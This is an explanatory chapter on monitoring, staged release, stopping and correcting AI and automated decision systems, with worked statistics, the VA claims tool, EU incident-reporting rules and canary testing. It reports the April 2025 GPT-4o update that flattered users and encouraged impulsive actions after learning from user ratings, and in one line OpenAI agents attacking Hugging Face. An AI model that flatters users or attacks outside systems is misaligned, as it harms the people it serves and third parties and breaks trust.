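Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications a month and 500 of the refusals are wrong. About 20% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 2% of those correctly refused. If every appeal is decided correctly, 100 of the 290 appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 34%, although only 5% of refusals are wrong. The 400 wrongly refused people who don't appeal get no correction.

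The table shows how these figures respond to different changes.

| Change | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 290 | 100 | 34% |
| The system makes twice as many wrong refusals | 1,000 | 380 | 200 | 53% |
| Everyone appeals twice as often | 500 | 580 | 200 | 34% |
| Only wrongly refused people appeal twice as often | 500 | 390 | 200 | 51% |

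The number of overturned decisions doubles in all three cases, but the system has got worse in only one. The overturn rate rules out a general increase in appeals as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish a doubling of errors from better legal help for people with strong cases. Staff could tell these two apart by re-examining a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. In 200 refusals, they would find about 20 errors if the error rate had doubled and about 10 if it hadn't.

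The overturn rate will also be too low if reviewers rely on the same automated summary as the first decision-maker and miss the same evidence.

### The dispute over Automated Decision Support

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool, Automated Decision Support, in December 2021 to speed up disability claims. KSL, a Utah news outlet, published an investigation of the tool by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The tool gathers a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders another medical examination. Human staff then use the summary as a reference when they decide how severe the condition is and how much to pay. This description fits a program with fixed rules at least as well as it fits a learned model.

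By law, the VA must help veterans gather evidence. It counted over 66,000 errors in this work in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the tool spread to more offices and medical conditions. It handled nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 and was handling 50,000 a month by April 2026. The VA denies that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary attributed the increase in errors to appeals, saying that the number of denials sent to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

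The raw count is inconclusive because the VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals. If errors per appeal had stayed constant, four times as many appeals would have raised the count from 66,000 to 264,000. That rise is about three-quarters of the actual increase. The periods don't match exactly, and if appeals had already risen between 2020 and 2021, the growth in appeals would explain less of the increase. Calculating an error rate would require the number of claims decided each year, which KSL doesn't give. The published counts also combine human and automated mistakes.

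The share of reviewed decisions sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%, which is harder for the VA to explain. More appeals wouldn't raise that share unless different kinds of cases were reaching review, which may have happened. Lawyers may select strong cases, and Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine whose case KSL describes, got a review after his attorney requested one. The types of claims also changed after Congress extended benefits in 2022 to more veterans exposed to toxic substances. The press secretary did not address the rising share when The Beam presented it to him.

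A VA official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years. This figure comes from a sample that includes approvals as well as denials, so it avoids the bias of appeals. But the tool was already in use two years earlier, so the comparison doesn't show what happened when the VA introduced it. The overall figure could also stay at 94% while denials became less accurate. If a third of the sample were denials, a fall in their accuracy from 92% to 86% would be offset by a rise in the accuracy of approvals from 95% to 98%.

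Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organization, that the tool often missed details. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. The VA had denied his asthma claim without an asthma examination. Such cases make it hard to accept the VA's statement that there is "no evidence" that the tool causes errors, but they don't show how many it causes.

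A better test would compare claims for the same condition at offices that had the tool and offices that didn't yet. VA staff could do this because the agency extended the tool to offices and conditions in stages. They would need to check a random sample of files for missing evidence, whether or not the veteran appealed.

### When outsiders find out first

Some people harmed by an AI system don't use it, so a feedback button wouldn't reach them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find that its agents had probably carried it out until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

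In other cases, an operator has the information but the public doesn't. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes records about a US program that uses AI to assess requests for certain medical services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records in March 2026. It published some in September and over 800 more pages on October 27. The group, which campaigns for tighter limits on such systems, says the September records show delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. The records don't provide an error rate, but they give other operators specific problems to look for.

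### Legal duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of *high-risk* systems, which include many used for hiring or public benefits, must monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Article 72 requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, dropped a proposed compulsory template for these plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Spain's AI regulator has already published its own guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests.

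Not every wrong output is a serious incident. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists the four kinds of harm that qualify, whether the system causes them directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

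The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It also sets these final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organization using the system learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
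|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. Reports on certain systems go to the EU's AI Office instead, mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms.

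The deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of a failure, so a provider that never detects one has nothing to report. The monitoring duty in Article 72 therefore matters more for early detection than the deadlines do.

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, but until the definition of high-risk systems applies, it is unclear which providers they bind. Most providers will therefore probably not have to report under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly,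 although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and notes that providers may group similar incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

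The rules are also unclear about many small harms with one cause. In the running example, a wrong decision costs $50, too little to count as serious harm to property, but the update adds $29,000 a day in such costs. If the decisions broke laws that protect individuals in several countries, they might count as a widespread infringement. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, and presented a draft on September 26 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft focuses on single events with one cause and neglects cumulative effects. They are mainly concerned with interactions between AI systems, but a single system that repeats a small mistake raises a similar problem.

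### Public incident databases

An operator can also learn from failures elsewhere. Rao and colleagues call poor sharing of incident information a general obstacle to monitoring. Public databases partly make up for it. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press reports, had reached 1697 by September 2026.

Those numbers are a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. One entry may describe a single patient and another a failure that affected thousands of people, and neither includes how many decisions the system got right. News coverage also favors cases with an identifiable victim, an arrest or a dramatic story, so a program that underpays thousands of people by a few dollars may never make the news. Four of five recent entries on the database's homepage in September 2026 involved people misusing technology: two police officers who tracked women with license-plate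 readers, a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and an attacker who reportedly planned a stabbing with ChatGPT. Only the fifth, about Green's medical record, described a system producing a wrong output.

Entries can also appear too late to give early warning. A Kansas television station reported one of the license-plate cases in October 2022, but the database did not list it until September 2026. A rise in new entries may therefore reflect the editors' work or journalists' interests more than any recent change in AI systems.

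The databases are more useful as a source of things to check. A clinic that uses transcription software could read about Green's case, pull every record in which the software noted illegal drug use, and compare a sample with the recordings or ask the patients. If 20 of 50 such notes proved false, the clinic would have found a failing slice without waiting for a patient to complain.

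## Staged release, stopping and repair

Reviews, alarm charts and complaints reveal a failure only after it has produced wrong decisions. An operator can limit these by releasing a new version in stages, giving it little or no influence at first. This helps only with failures that the operator's own changes cause, but Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new program versions and changed settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Staged release would not help with a broken data feed or a new law, so the operator also needs a way to stop the system quickly and correct past decisions.

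### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the new version receives real cases alongside the old one, and staff record its answers. The old version still makes every decision, so a fault in the new one harms nobody.

In the running example, the faulty update would make the two versions disagree on roughly 580 cases a day. Suppose they also differed harmlessly on another 1,000. If staff used their 500 daily reviews on disagreements, they would find about 180 of the new errors on the first day, compared with about three in a random sample of 500.

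In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on new patients without showing the predictions to their doctors. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On stored images, the model had an AUC of 0.90, where 1 means ranking every case correctly and 0.5 means doing no better than guessing. When a research team ran the silent trial from August to December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

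The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.84, and on a later group of patients it was 0.92. The later result is better evidence that the repair works, because the team had found the repair by experimenting on the first group.

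Shadow running roughly doubles the computing cost and misses some faults. Google warns that the two versions can influence each other. If they share a store of recent results, for example, the new version may look faster than it is. The operator also has to prevent the shadow version from acting, or the system might send every payment twice. With a chatbot, the user replies to the old version's answer, so staff can't see how a conversation with the new version would have developed.

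### Canary release

In a *canary release*, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of the traffic for a limited time. The rest, called the control, stays on the old version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point. That rise may be hard to see, so staff have to count errors separately for each version.

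In the running example, staff can send 1% of traffic to the new version and use all 500 daily reviews on it. Each review provides as much evidence as it would after a full release, so CUSUM still takes 5.4 days on average to raise an alarm. But the new version handles only 20 of the slice's cases a day, so it adds about 6 wrong decisions a day instead of 580.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Reviews a day | Average delay | Extra wrong decisions a day | Extra wrong decisions before the alarm |
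|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5.4 days | 580 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 500 | 5.4 days | 58 | 310 |
| 1% | 500 | 5.4 days | 5.8 | 31 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 5.4 days | 2.9 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27 days | 0.6 | 16 |

If the new version handles less than 0.5% of decisions, staff have fewer than 500 a day to review. Harm and evidence then both accumulate more slowly, and the number of wrong decisions before the alarm stays at 16. At 0.5% or less, staff can review every decision the new version makes. If those decisions can wait for the review, the errors that reviewers catch can be stopped before they affect anyone.

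Using every review on the canary leaves the other 99% of decisions unchecked. If staff keep 100 of the 500 reviews for the old version, the average delay rises to 6.8 days, and about eight more people get a wrong decision. That tradeoff seems reasonable because staff can keep watching the rest of the traffic.

Staff can compare the canary either with the approved 1% baseline or with the control on the same day. Comparing it with the control removes the effect of days with harder cases, because both versions get the same mix. But splitting 500 reviews equally between the two versions gives the measured difference four times the variance it would have if all 500 went to the canary and the result were compared with a known baseline. Same-day comparison is therefore better suited to measures that a computer can count on every request, such as refusals.

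*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers running canaries at Netflix raised the risk of false alarms by repeating tests that are valid only when run once. The paper proposes anytime-valid tests, which remain valid however often developers check the results, and a rule for ending a canary that finds nothing. Developers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and the test ends once it can rule out anything larger. They can calculate in advance the most data this could require.

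The Netflix tests also compare whole distributions, because averages can hide a fault. If a new version makes most films start slightly sooner and a few start very late, the average delay may not change. The new version fails if the data show it is less likely than the old one to start a film within some time limit, however short or long. This comparison takes many measurements. Even if the data are checked only once, at 95% confidence, 500 measurements per version leave a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points around each version's distribution curve, while 100,000 leave less than half a point.

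### Widening in steps

If a canary passes, staff give the new version more traffic and check it again. Google recommends judging the first small stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leaving subtler measures for larger stages.

Each stage has to last long enough for staff to detect a fault. If staff run the 1% canary for one day and halt the release at 10 or more errors in 500 reviews, they will halt 3% of sound releases but catch only 27% of faulty ones like the update in the running example. Over five days, they will find an average of 25 errors in 2,500 reviews if the new version is sound and about 40 if it has the fault. If they halt at 34 or more, they will stop about 5% of sound releases and catch 83% of faulty ones.

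The other 17% of faulty releases go on to the next stage. With five days each at 1%, 10% and 50% of traffic, the faulty update would cause about 120 extra wrong decisions on average before it was halted or released to everyone. About one faulty release in 200 would pass all three stages. However, each stage adds another chance of halting a sound release by mistake, and a useful improvement takes at least 15 days to reach everyone. Companies that release daily can't wait that long, especially if they follow Google's advice to run only one canary at a time.

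### Keeping a group on the old version

A canary ends when everyone has the new version, so staff can no longer compare it with the old one. They can keep the comparison by leaving a small random group of users, called a *holdback*, on the old version.

A holdback can reveal a small rise in refusals that daily swings would otherwise hide. In the earlier example, the update raises the refusal rate from 20% to 20.58%. A holdback with 1% of the traffic handles 30,000 cases in a month, enough to measure its refusal rate with a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. The 0.58-point gap between the groups would be about 2.5 standard errors. Daily swings would largely cancel out because they affect both groups.

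A holdback is slow to reveal an urgent fault, but it suits effects that build up over months, such as users losing trust in a chatbot. To measure these effects, staff have to assign people to the holdback rather than individual requests, because assigning by request could expose the same person to both versions.

Members of the group miss improvements and may suffer errors that the new version has fixed. The operator also has to maintain the old version and apply security patches to it. A sensible compromise is to keep the group permanently but change its members and move it to a more recent version every few months.

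### What a canary misses

Some failures appear only under full load. Google notes that performance faults usually show up when a system is busy, so a canary release run at a quiet hour may miss them. Anthropic's routing error, for example, became far more widespread after a load-balancing change.

Other failures take time to appear. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors software updates in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update because a script had skipped one hardware model, leaving it with old firmware and a new driver. The idle-session bug in Claude Code likewise needed more than an hour to appear.

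Rare cases may not reach a canary. A 1% canary in the running example handles 1,000 decisions a day, so a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 takes ten days on average to occur there. A canary that runs in only one region can also miss faults that occur only in other regions. One Azure update passed its early stages and then failed in a French region, where it exposed a bug that another component had introduced.

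Comparing the two versions also won't reveal a failure that affects both. If the new version overloads a database they share, both may slow down. Google therefore advises checking metrics against absolute limits as well.

There is little evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze itself estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That estimate is for ordinary software.

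Finally, a canary can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, however long it runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that did well in tests but was withdrawn by the company within days. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

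OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o is trained further to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a new source of ratings, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main rating signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable.

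Before the release, OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. In *A/B tests*, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the checks required for release measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to these testers' impressions and released the model.

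| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | Early use and feedback had made the problem clear; late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the thumbs-up ratings that had also helped to train the model. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely, though a longer one might have helped if users tired of the flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

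A slower release would probably have limited the harm. The release took about a day, but OpenAI needed two more days to recognize the problem. Holding the release at 5% over the weekend would have exposed roughly 25 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI might then have taken longer to notice the problem, because fewer people would have complained.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, said that the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' doubts. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call. That is clear in hindsight, but nobody can calculate how much weight those doubts deserved at the time without knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

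OpenAI then changed its launch process. Problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to describe even small updates in future. These measures address the fault that OpenAI had just found, though the volunteers and hands-on testers have the best chance of noticing a different one.

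### When to stop

After an alarm, staff can stop the system at once or keep it running while they find out whether the failure is real. Suppose finding out takes a day. If they stop first, they pay the cost of doing without the system for that day, *C*. If they keep it running, they lose an amount *L* if the failure is real and nothing if it isn't. With a probability *p* that the failure is real, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*, so they should stop first when

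*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In the running example, waiting costs $29,000 a day if the failure is real. If a day's stop costs $10,000 (an invented figure), the threshold is

10,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 34%

Stopping can be justified even when staff think a failure is less likely than not. If the $10,000 is a one-time cost that they would have to pay anyway once they confirmed a failure, stopping early wastes the money only when the alarm is false, and the threshold for stopping falls to 10,000 ÷ 39,000, or 26%.

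The share of alarms that are real gives a first estimate of *p*. With two real failures and about 1.8 false alarms a year, as before, that share is

2 ÷ (2 + 1.8) ≈ 52%

This is well above 34%. Waiting a day costs an expected $15,000, so stopping first and confirming afterwards saves about $5,000 per alarm. If the clustering and replay tests take only an hour, running them before stopping still makes sense, because waiting an hour costs an expected $630 and may avoid an unnecessary stop.

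A canary makes stopping much cheaper, because the old version is already handling 99% of the traffic and staff only need to give it the remaining 1%. The loss from waiting also falls, to $290 a day, but a stop costs only $50, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 17%.

### When most alarms are false

The calculation changes completely if staff set their alarms carelessly. Suppose they run 50 daily alarms, each with a 1% chance of going off when nothing is wrong. That produces one false alarm every two days on average, or about 182 a year:

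2 ÷ (2 + 182) ≈ 1%

Waiting a day after such an alarm has an expected cost of $310, so a $10,000 stop isn't worth it. Stopping every time would cost about $1.8 million a year. Staff who keep working after an alarm are therefore acting sensibly each time, but they will also keep working after the two real alarms.

The best remedy is the stricter limit described earlier, one false alarm per chart in 10,000 days. Until that limit is in place, staff can test 50 new cases from the slice that set off the alarm. A healthy slice produces five or more errors in about 1.5 of every 10,000 such samples, while a slice with a 30% error rate does so in almost all of them. If staff find five or more errors, the probability that the failure is real rises from 1% to about 99%.

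People who hear many false alarms may also become slower to respond to real ones, which is called *alarm fatigue*. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in 77 intensive-care beds during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 of the alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

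In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were not actionable. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how long nurses outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm.

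| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw figures for the ward, the median response was fastest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes. But a quarter of responses in that group took longer than 57 minutes, while after 0–29 alarms a quarter took longer than 18 minutes. The slowdown was therefore concentrated among the slowest responses.

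The study doesn't prove that alarms caused the delays. Nurses with more demanding patients may have both heard more alarms and had less time to respond, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload. An AI operator's staff might get a few alarms a week rather than dozens in two hours, so these response times don't apply to them. But the hospital data show that people can work for years with alarms that are mostly false.

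### Automatic stops and human decisions

A program can stop a release within minutes at any hour. If an alarm in the running example goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the failure costs over $70,000 in the meantime.

The best evidence on automatic stops comes from Gandalf, the Azure monitoring system. Azure's updates are ordinary software rather than AI models, and a crash is much easier to detect than a bad answer. Gandalf looks for rises in faults, identifies the recent update that best explains their timing and location, and halts that update if the effect is serious enough. It decides in about five minutes for faults that appear quickly, and a separate analysis looks for slower ones over 30 days.

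Over about eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' machines, and 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. It also evaluated more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage those machines. It reported 39 incidents in these releases, two of which were false alarms, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues give a recall, or share of real faults caught, of 99.8%, but catching 37 faults and missing two gives 95%. The published figure instead fits the share of approved releases that were sound. For both kinds of software, more than nine alarms in ten were real, far above the 34% threshold in the running example.

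People can also be wrong to overrule an automatic stop. When Gandalf halted one update at an early stage, the team responsible said, based on past experience, that the update had not caused the faults, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf halted it again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that the update had caused the faults. By then, they had reached some customers, though not the main service.

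Gandalf makes mistakes. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing any immediate trouble. The faults began only when a customer's later update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to that update. A program also can't act on something it doesn't measure, such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

Automatic stopping therefore suits cases where the signal is clear and the stop is reversible and causes little disruption, such as withdrawing a canary release. A person should decide whether to stop a system when stopping it could do serious harm, for example by delaying urgent medical decisions. Anyone responsible for a system should be able to stop it without proving that it is faulty, but restarting it should require a written reason. That requirement would have made the Azure manager look at the evidence before continuing.

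### What to use instead

The usual fallback is the old version, because staff know how it performs. Google describes blue/green deployment, in which the operator keeps two complete copies of a system and can return to the old one by redirecting traffic. This needs twice the resources. Without such preparation, returning to the old version can take time, as it did for OpenAI, which needed 24 hours. A partial repair, such as OpenAI's change to the prompt, can reduce the harm in the meantime.

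Returning to an old version does not help if a change in the world caused the failure. After a change in the law, for example, both versions will apply the old rule. Returning to an old version can also restore a security hole, or fail because the format of the stored data has changed.

People can take over the system's decisions if there are enough staff. The running example has too few to decide every case by hand. The failing slice alone has four times as many cases as they now review, and deciding a case from scratch usually takes longer than checking an answer. An operator that knows which slice has failed can still send its most urgent cases to people and leave the rest of the system running.

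The last option is to postpone the decision. This works for a refund that can wait until tomorrow, but a family waiting for a benefit may be unable to pay the rent. Before a failure occurs, staff should estimate the harm from delay for each type of decision, so they can count it among the harms of stopping the system.

### Finding and correcting past decisions

After the stop, staff find and correct the wrong decisions already made. This *look-back* is possible only if the operator kept suitable records. Gandalf records the time, location and hardware type of every update and fault, along with the software version of each update and the kind of each fault. An operator needs more information than this to correct decisions about people.

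| Record for each decision | Use in the look-back |
|---|---|
| Time, software version, prompt, settings and server | Show which decisions the fault could have affected |
| The input exactly as the system received it | Allows staff to run the case again |
| The output and any action that followed | Show what staff may have to reverse |
| The person affected and anyone who received the result | Show whom to contact |

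The operator needs the exact original input to rerun a case reliably, because source data change. If a customer's address has since been updated, using today's record may hide the mistake. But stored inputs contain private information, so the operator should limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. That period has to be longer than a failure could plausibly go unnoticed.

Staff should first save a copy of the faulty version, so that they can reproduce the failure and preserve evidence for any official investigation. They should then identify the period affected, counting from the update, when the failure began, rather than from the alarm. If the alarm came on day 5 and staff corrected only the decisions made after it, about 2,900 wrong decisions would remain uncorrected.

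Next, they run the affected cases again on the repaired version or the old one and compare the results with the recorded outputs. They shouldn't replace the recorded outputs with fresh answers from the faulty version, because a fresh answer may happen to be right where the recorded one was wrong. If the running example's failure lasted ten days, the results would differ in about 6,000 of the slice's 20,000 cases. Reviewing those would cost $12,000, compared with $40,000 for the whole slice. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases would show whether both versions had made the same mistakes.

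Staff also have to check the boundaries of the slice. They can use both versions to process a random sample of cases from outside it and another from just before the update. If the versions disagree more often on the cases outside the slice than on those from before the update, the failure probably reached further than staff thought.

Correcting the system's own record may not be enough. A wrongful refusal may have affected a later decision or reached another company, and wrong outputs may have entered the next version's training data. Staff have to trace each wrong result everywhere it was used. They should start with the people further delay would harm most, such as those without income or medical treatment.

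The operator should contact everyone affected, whether or not they complained. At the complaint rates assumed earlier, only about 60 of the 6,000 people with wrong decisions would have complained. The message should explain what went wrong, what the operator has corrected and how to challenge the result. People who missed an appeal deadline because of the error should get a new one. Staff who handle complaints need the same information before the messages go out. The operator must also tell any organization that received the wrong results, and the regulator where the law requires it.

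Some mistakes will have benefited people, for example by giving them refunds they weren't due. The operator has to decide whether to ask for the money back, and for small sums it may be cheaper and fairer to let people keep it. A person should make that decision, because a program that automatically demanded repayment could cause a second systematic failure.

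## What late detection costs

The amount of damage that a look-back has to repair depends mainly on how long the failure ran. If a failure does the same harm every day, it costs

decisions per day × added error rate × cost per error × days undetected

In the running example, each day costs

100,000 × 0.0058 × $50 = $29,000

Strictly, the last term should run until staff stop the system. The table uses the average delays calculated earlier for the two kinds of alarm chart and adds an operator that audits its system only once a quarter.

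| How staff find the failure | Average delay | Extra wrong decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chart for each slice | 1.3 days | 750 | About $40,000 |
| One chart for all traffic | 5.4 days | 3,100 | About $160,000 |
| Quarterly audit | 45 days | 26,000 | About $1.3 million |

The 45-day figure holds only if the audit never misses a failure. Even then, a failure that starts just after an audit runs for 90 days and costs $2.6 million. Checking 45,000 decisions at the end of the quarter costs $90,000, the same as checking 500 a day, but the daily checks would save more than $1.1 million per failure.

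### What bends the line

Some wrong decisions keep costing money after the system makes them. If a system wrongly grants monthly benefits, a failure that goes undetected for twice as long produces twice as many wrong grants, and the agency will have paid each one for twice as long on average, so the total loss is four times as large. Wrong decisions can also cause others, such as when a mistaken debt lowers someone's credit score and a bank then refuses them a loan.

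Deadlines make old errors more expensive than new ones. Suppose people have 60 days to appeal, and an error costs $150 instead of $50 once the deadline has passed (invented figures). A failure found after 45 days still costs $1.3 million. One found after 90 days costs $4.4 million instead of $2.6 million, because a third of the errors are more than 60 days old. The average cost under quarterly audits rises to $1.6 million, although the average delay is still 45 days. The deadline adds little to the costs of an operator whose chart usually raises an alarm within a week or two.

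If an operator trains the next version of a system on its recent outputs, a failure caught the day after retraining could take far more work to fix than one caught the day before. The new version may learn the wrong answers as correct ones. Undoing the update that caused the failure would then no longer end it, and staff would have to clean the data and train again.

Legal liability can also rise abruptly. Few people would hire a lawyer over $50, but a law firm might take on a case for 26,000 people who have each lost $50. An operator may owe more if it carried on after a warning than if it didn't know about the failure.

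With other errors, harm grows more slowly as detection is delayed. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid will probably call, and the customer can then pay it and correct the date. If a wrong decision costs only $2 because staff can easily reverse it, the running example loses $1,160 a day instead of $29,000. Repeated errors may also add little harm when they affect the same people, such as users who see the same wrong opening hours every day. And if a system scores everyone in a single batch, all the wrong scores exist from the first day, so a delay adds no more of them, although it gives people time to act on them.

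### How many reviews to pay for

More reviews shorten the delay but cost money every day, including the days when nothing is wrong. Five quantities determine the best number:

- *n* is the number of reviews a day.
- *r* is the cost of one review, here $2.
- λ is the average number of new failures a day, here 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.0055.
- *H* is the harm an undetected failure does in a day, here $29,000.
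- *K* is the average number of reviews between the start of a failure and the alarm.

Staff who do *n* reviews a day need *K*/*n* days to reach the alarm, so each failure costs *H* × *K*/*n*. The average total cost per day is therefore

*r* × *n* + λ × *H* × *K* ÷ *n*

The first term rises with *n* and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more review costs exactly as much as it saves, which means that its derivative is zero:

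*r* − λ*HK* ÷ *n*² = 0

*n** = √(λ*HK* ÷ *r*)

With one chart for all traffic, *K* is about 2,700. With a separate chart for each slice, the alarm goes off after 13 reviews from the failing slice. That slice receives one review in 50, so *K* is about 650.

| | *K* | Best number of reviews a day | Reviews per year | Failures per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chart for all traffic | 2,700 | About 460 | $340,000 | $340,000 | $680,000 |
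| A chart for each slice | 650 | About 230 | $165,000 | $165,000 | $330,000 |

The current 500 reviews a day are close to ideal for the overall chart. Charting the slices separately halves both the ideal number of reviews and the total cost. An operator that added slice charts and kept all 500 reviews would find failures sooner but spend about $110,000 a year more than necessary.

At the best number of reviews, reviews and undetected failures cost the same each year, so an operator whose undetected failures cost ten times as much as its reviews is reviewing too little. The operator doesn't need to estimate the best number precisely, because doing half or twice as many reviews raises the total cost by only 25%. The best number grows with the square root of the harm per failure, so a system whose failures each do four times as much harm needs only twice as many reviews.

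### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the harm up to the alarm. If staff then need a day to confirm the failure and stop the system, each failure costs another $29,000, however many reviews they do. This doesn't change the best number of reviews, but it makes a faster stop worth paying for. With slice charts and 230 reviews a day, detection takes 2.9 days on average, so one day of confirmation adds about a third to the cost.

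False alarms matter little here. Each kind of chart raises one about every 100,000 reviews. If each false alarm leads to a stop that costs $10,000, this adds 10 cents to the cost of a review and lowers the best number by about 2%. False alarms would matter much more with the carelessly set limits described in the previous section.

The formula also assumes that all failures are alike. On the overall chart, small failures can do more harm than large ones because they take much longer to find. These figures use the delays of the CUSUM tuned to 1.58%.

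| Error rate after the failure starts | Extra wrong decisions a day | Average delay | Cost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 200 | 28 days | $280,000 |
| 1.58% | 580 | 5.4 days | $160,000 |
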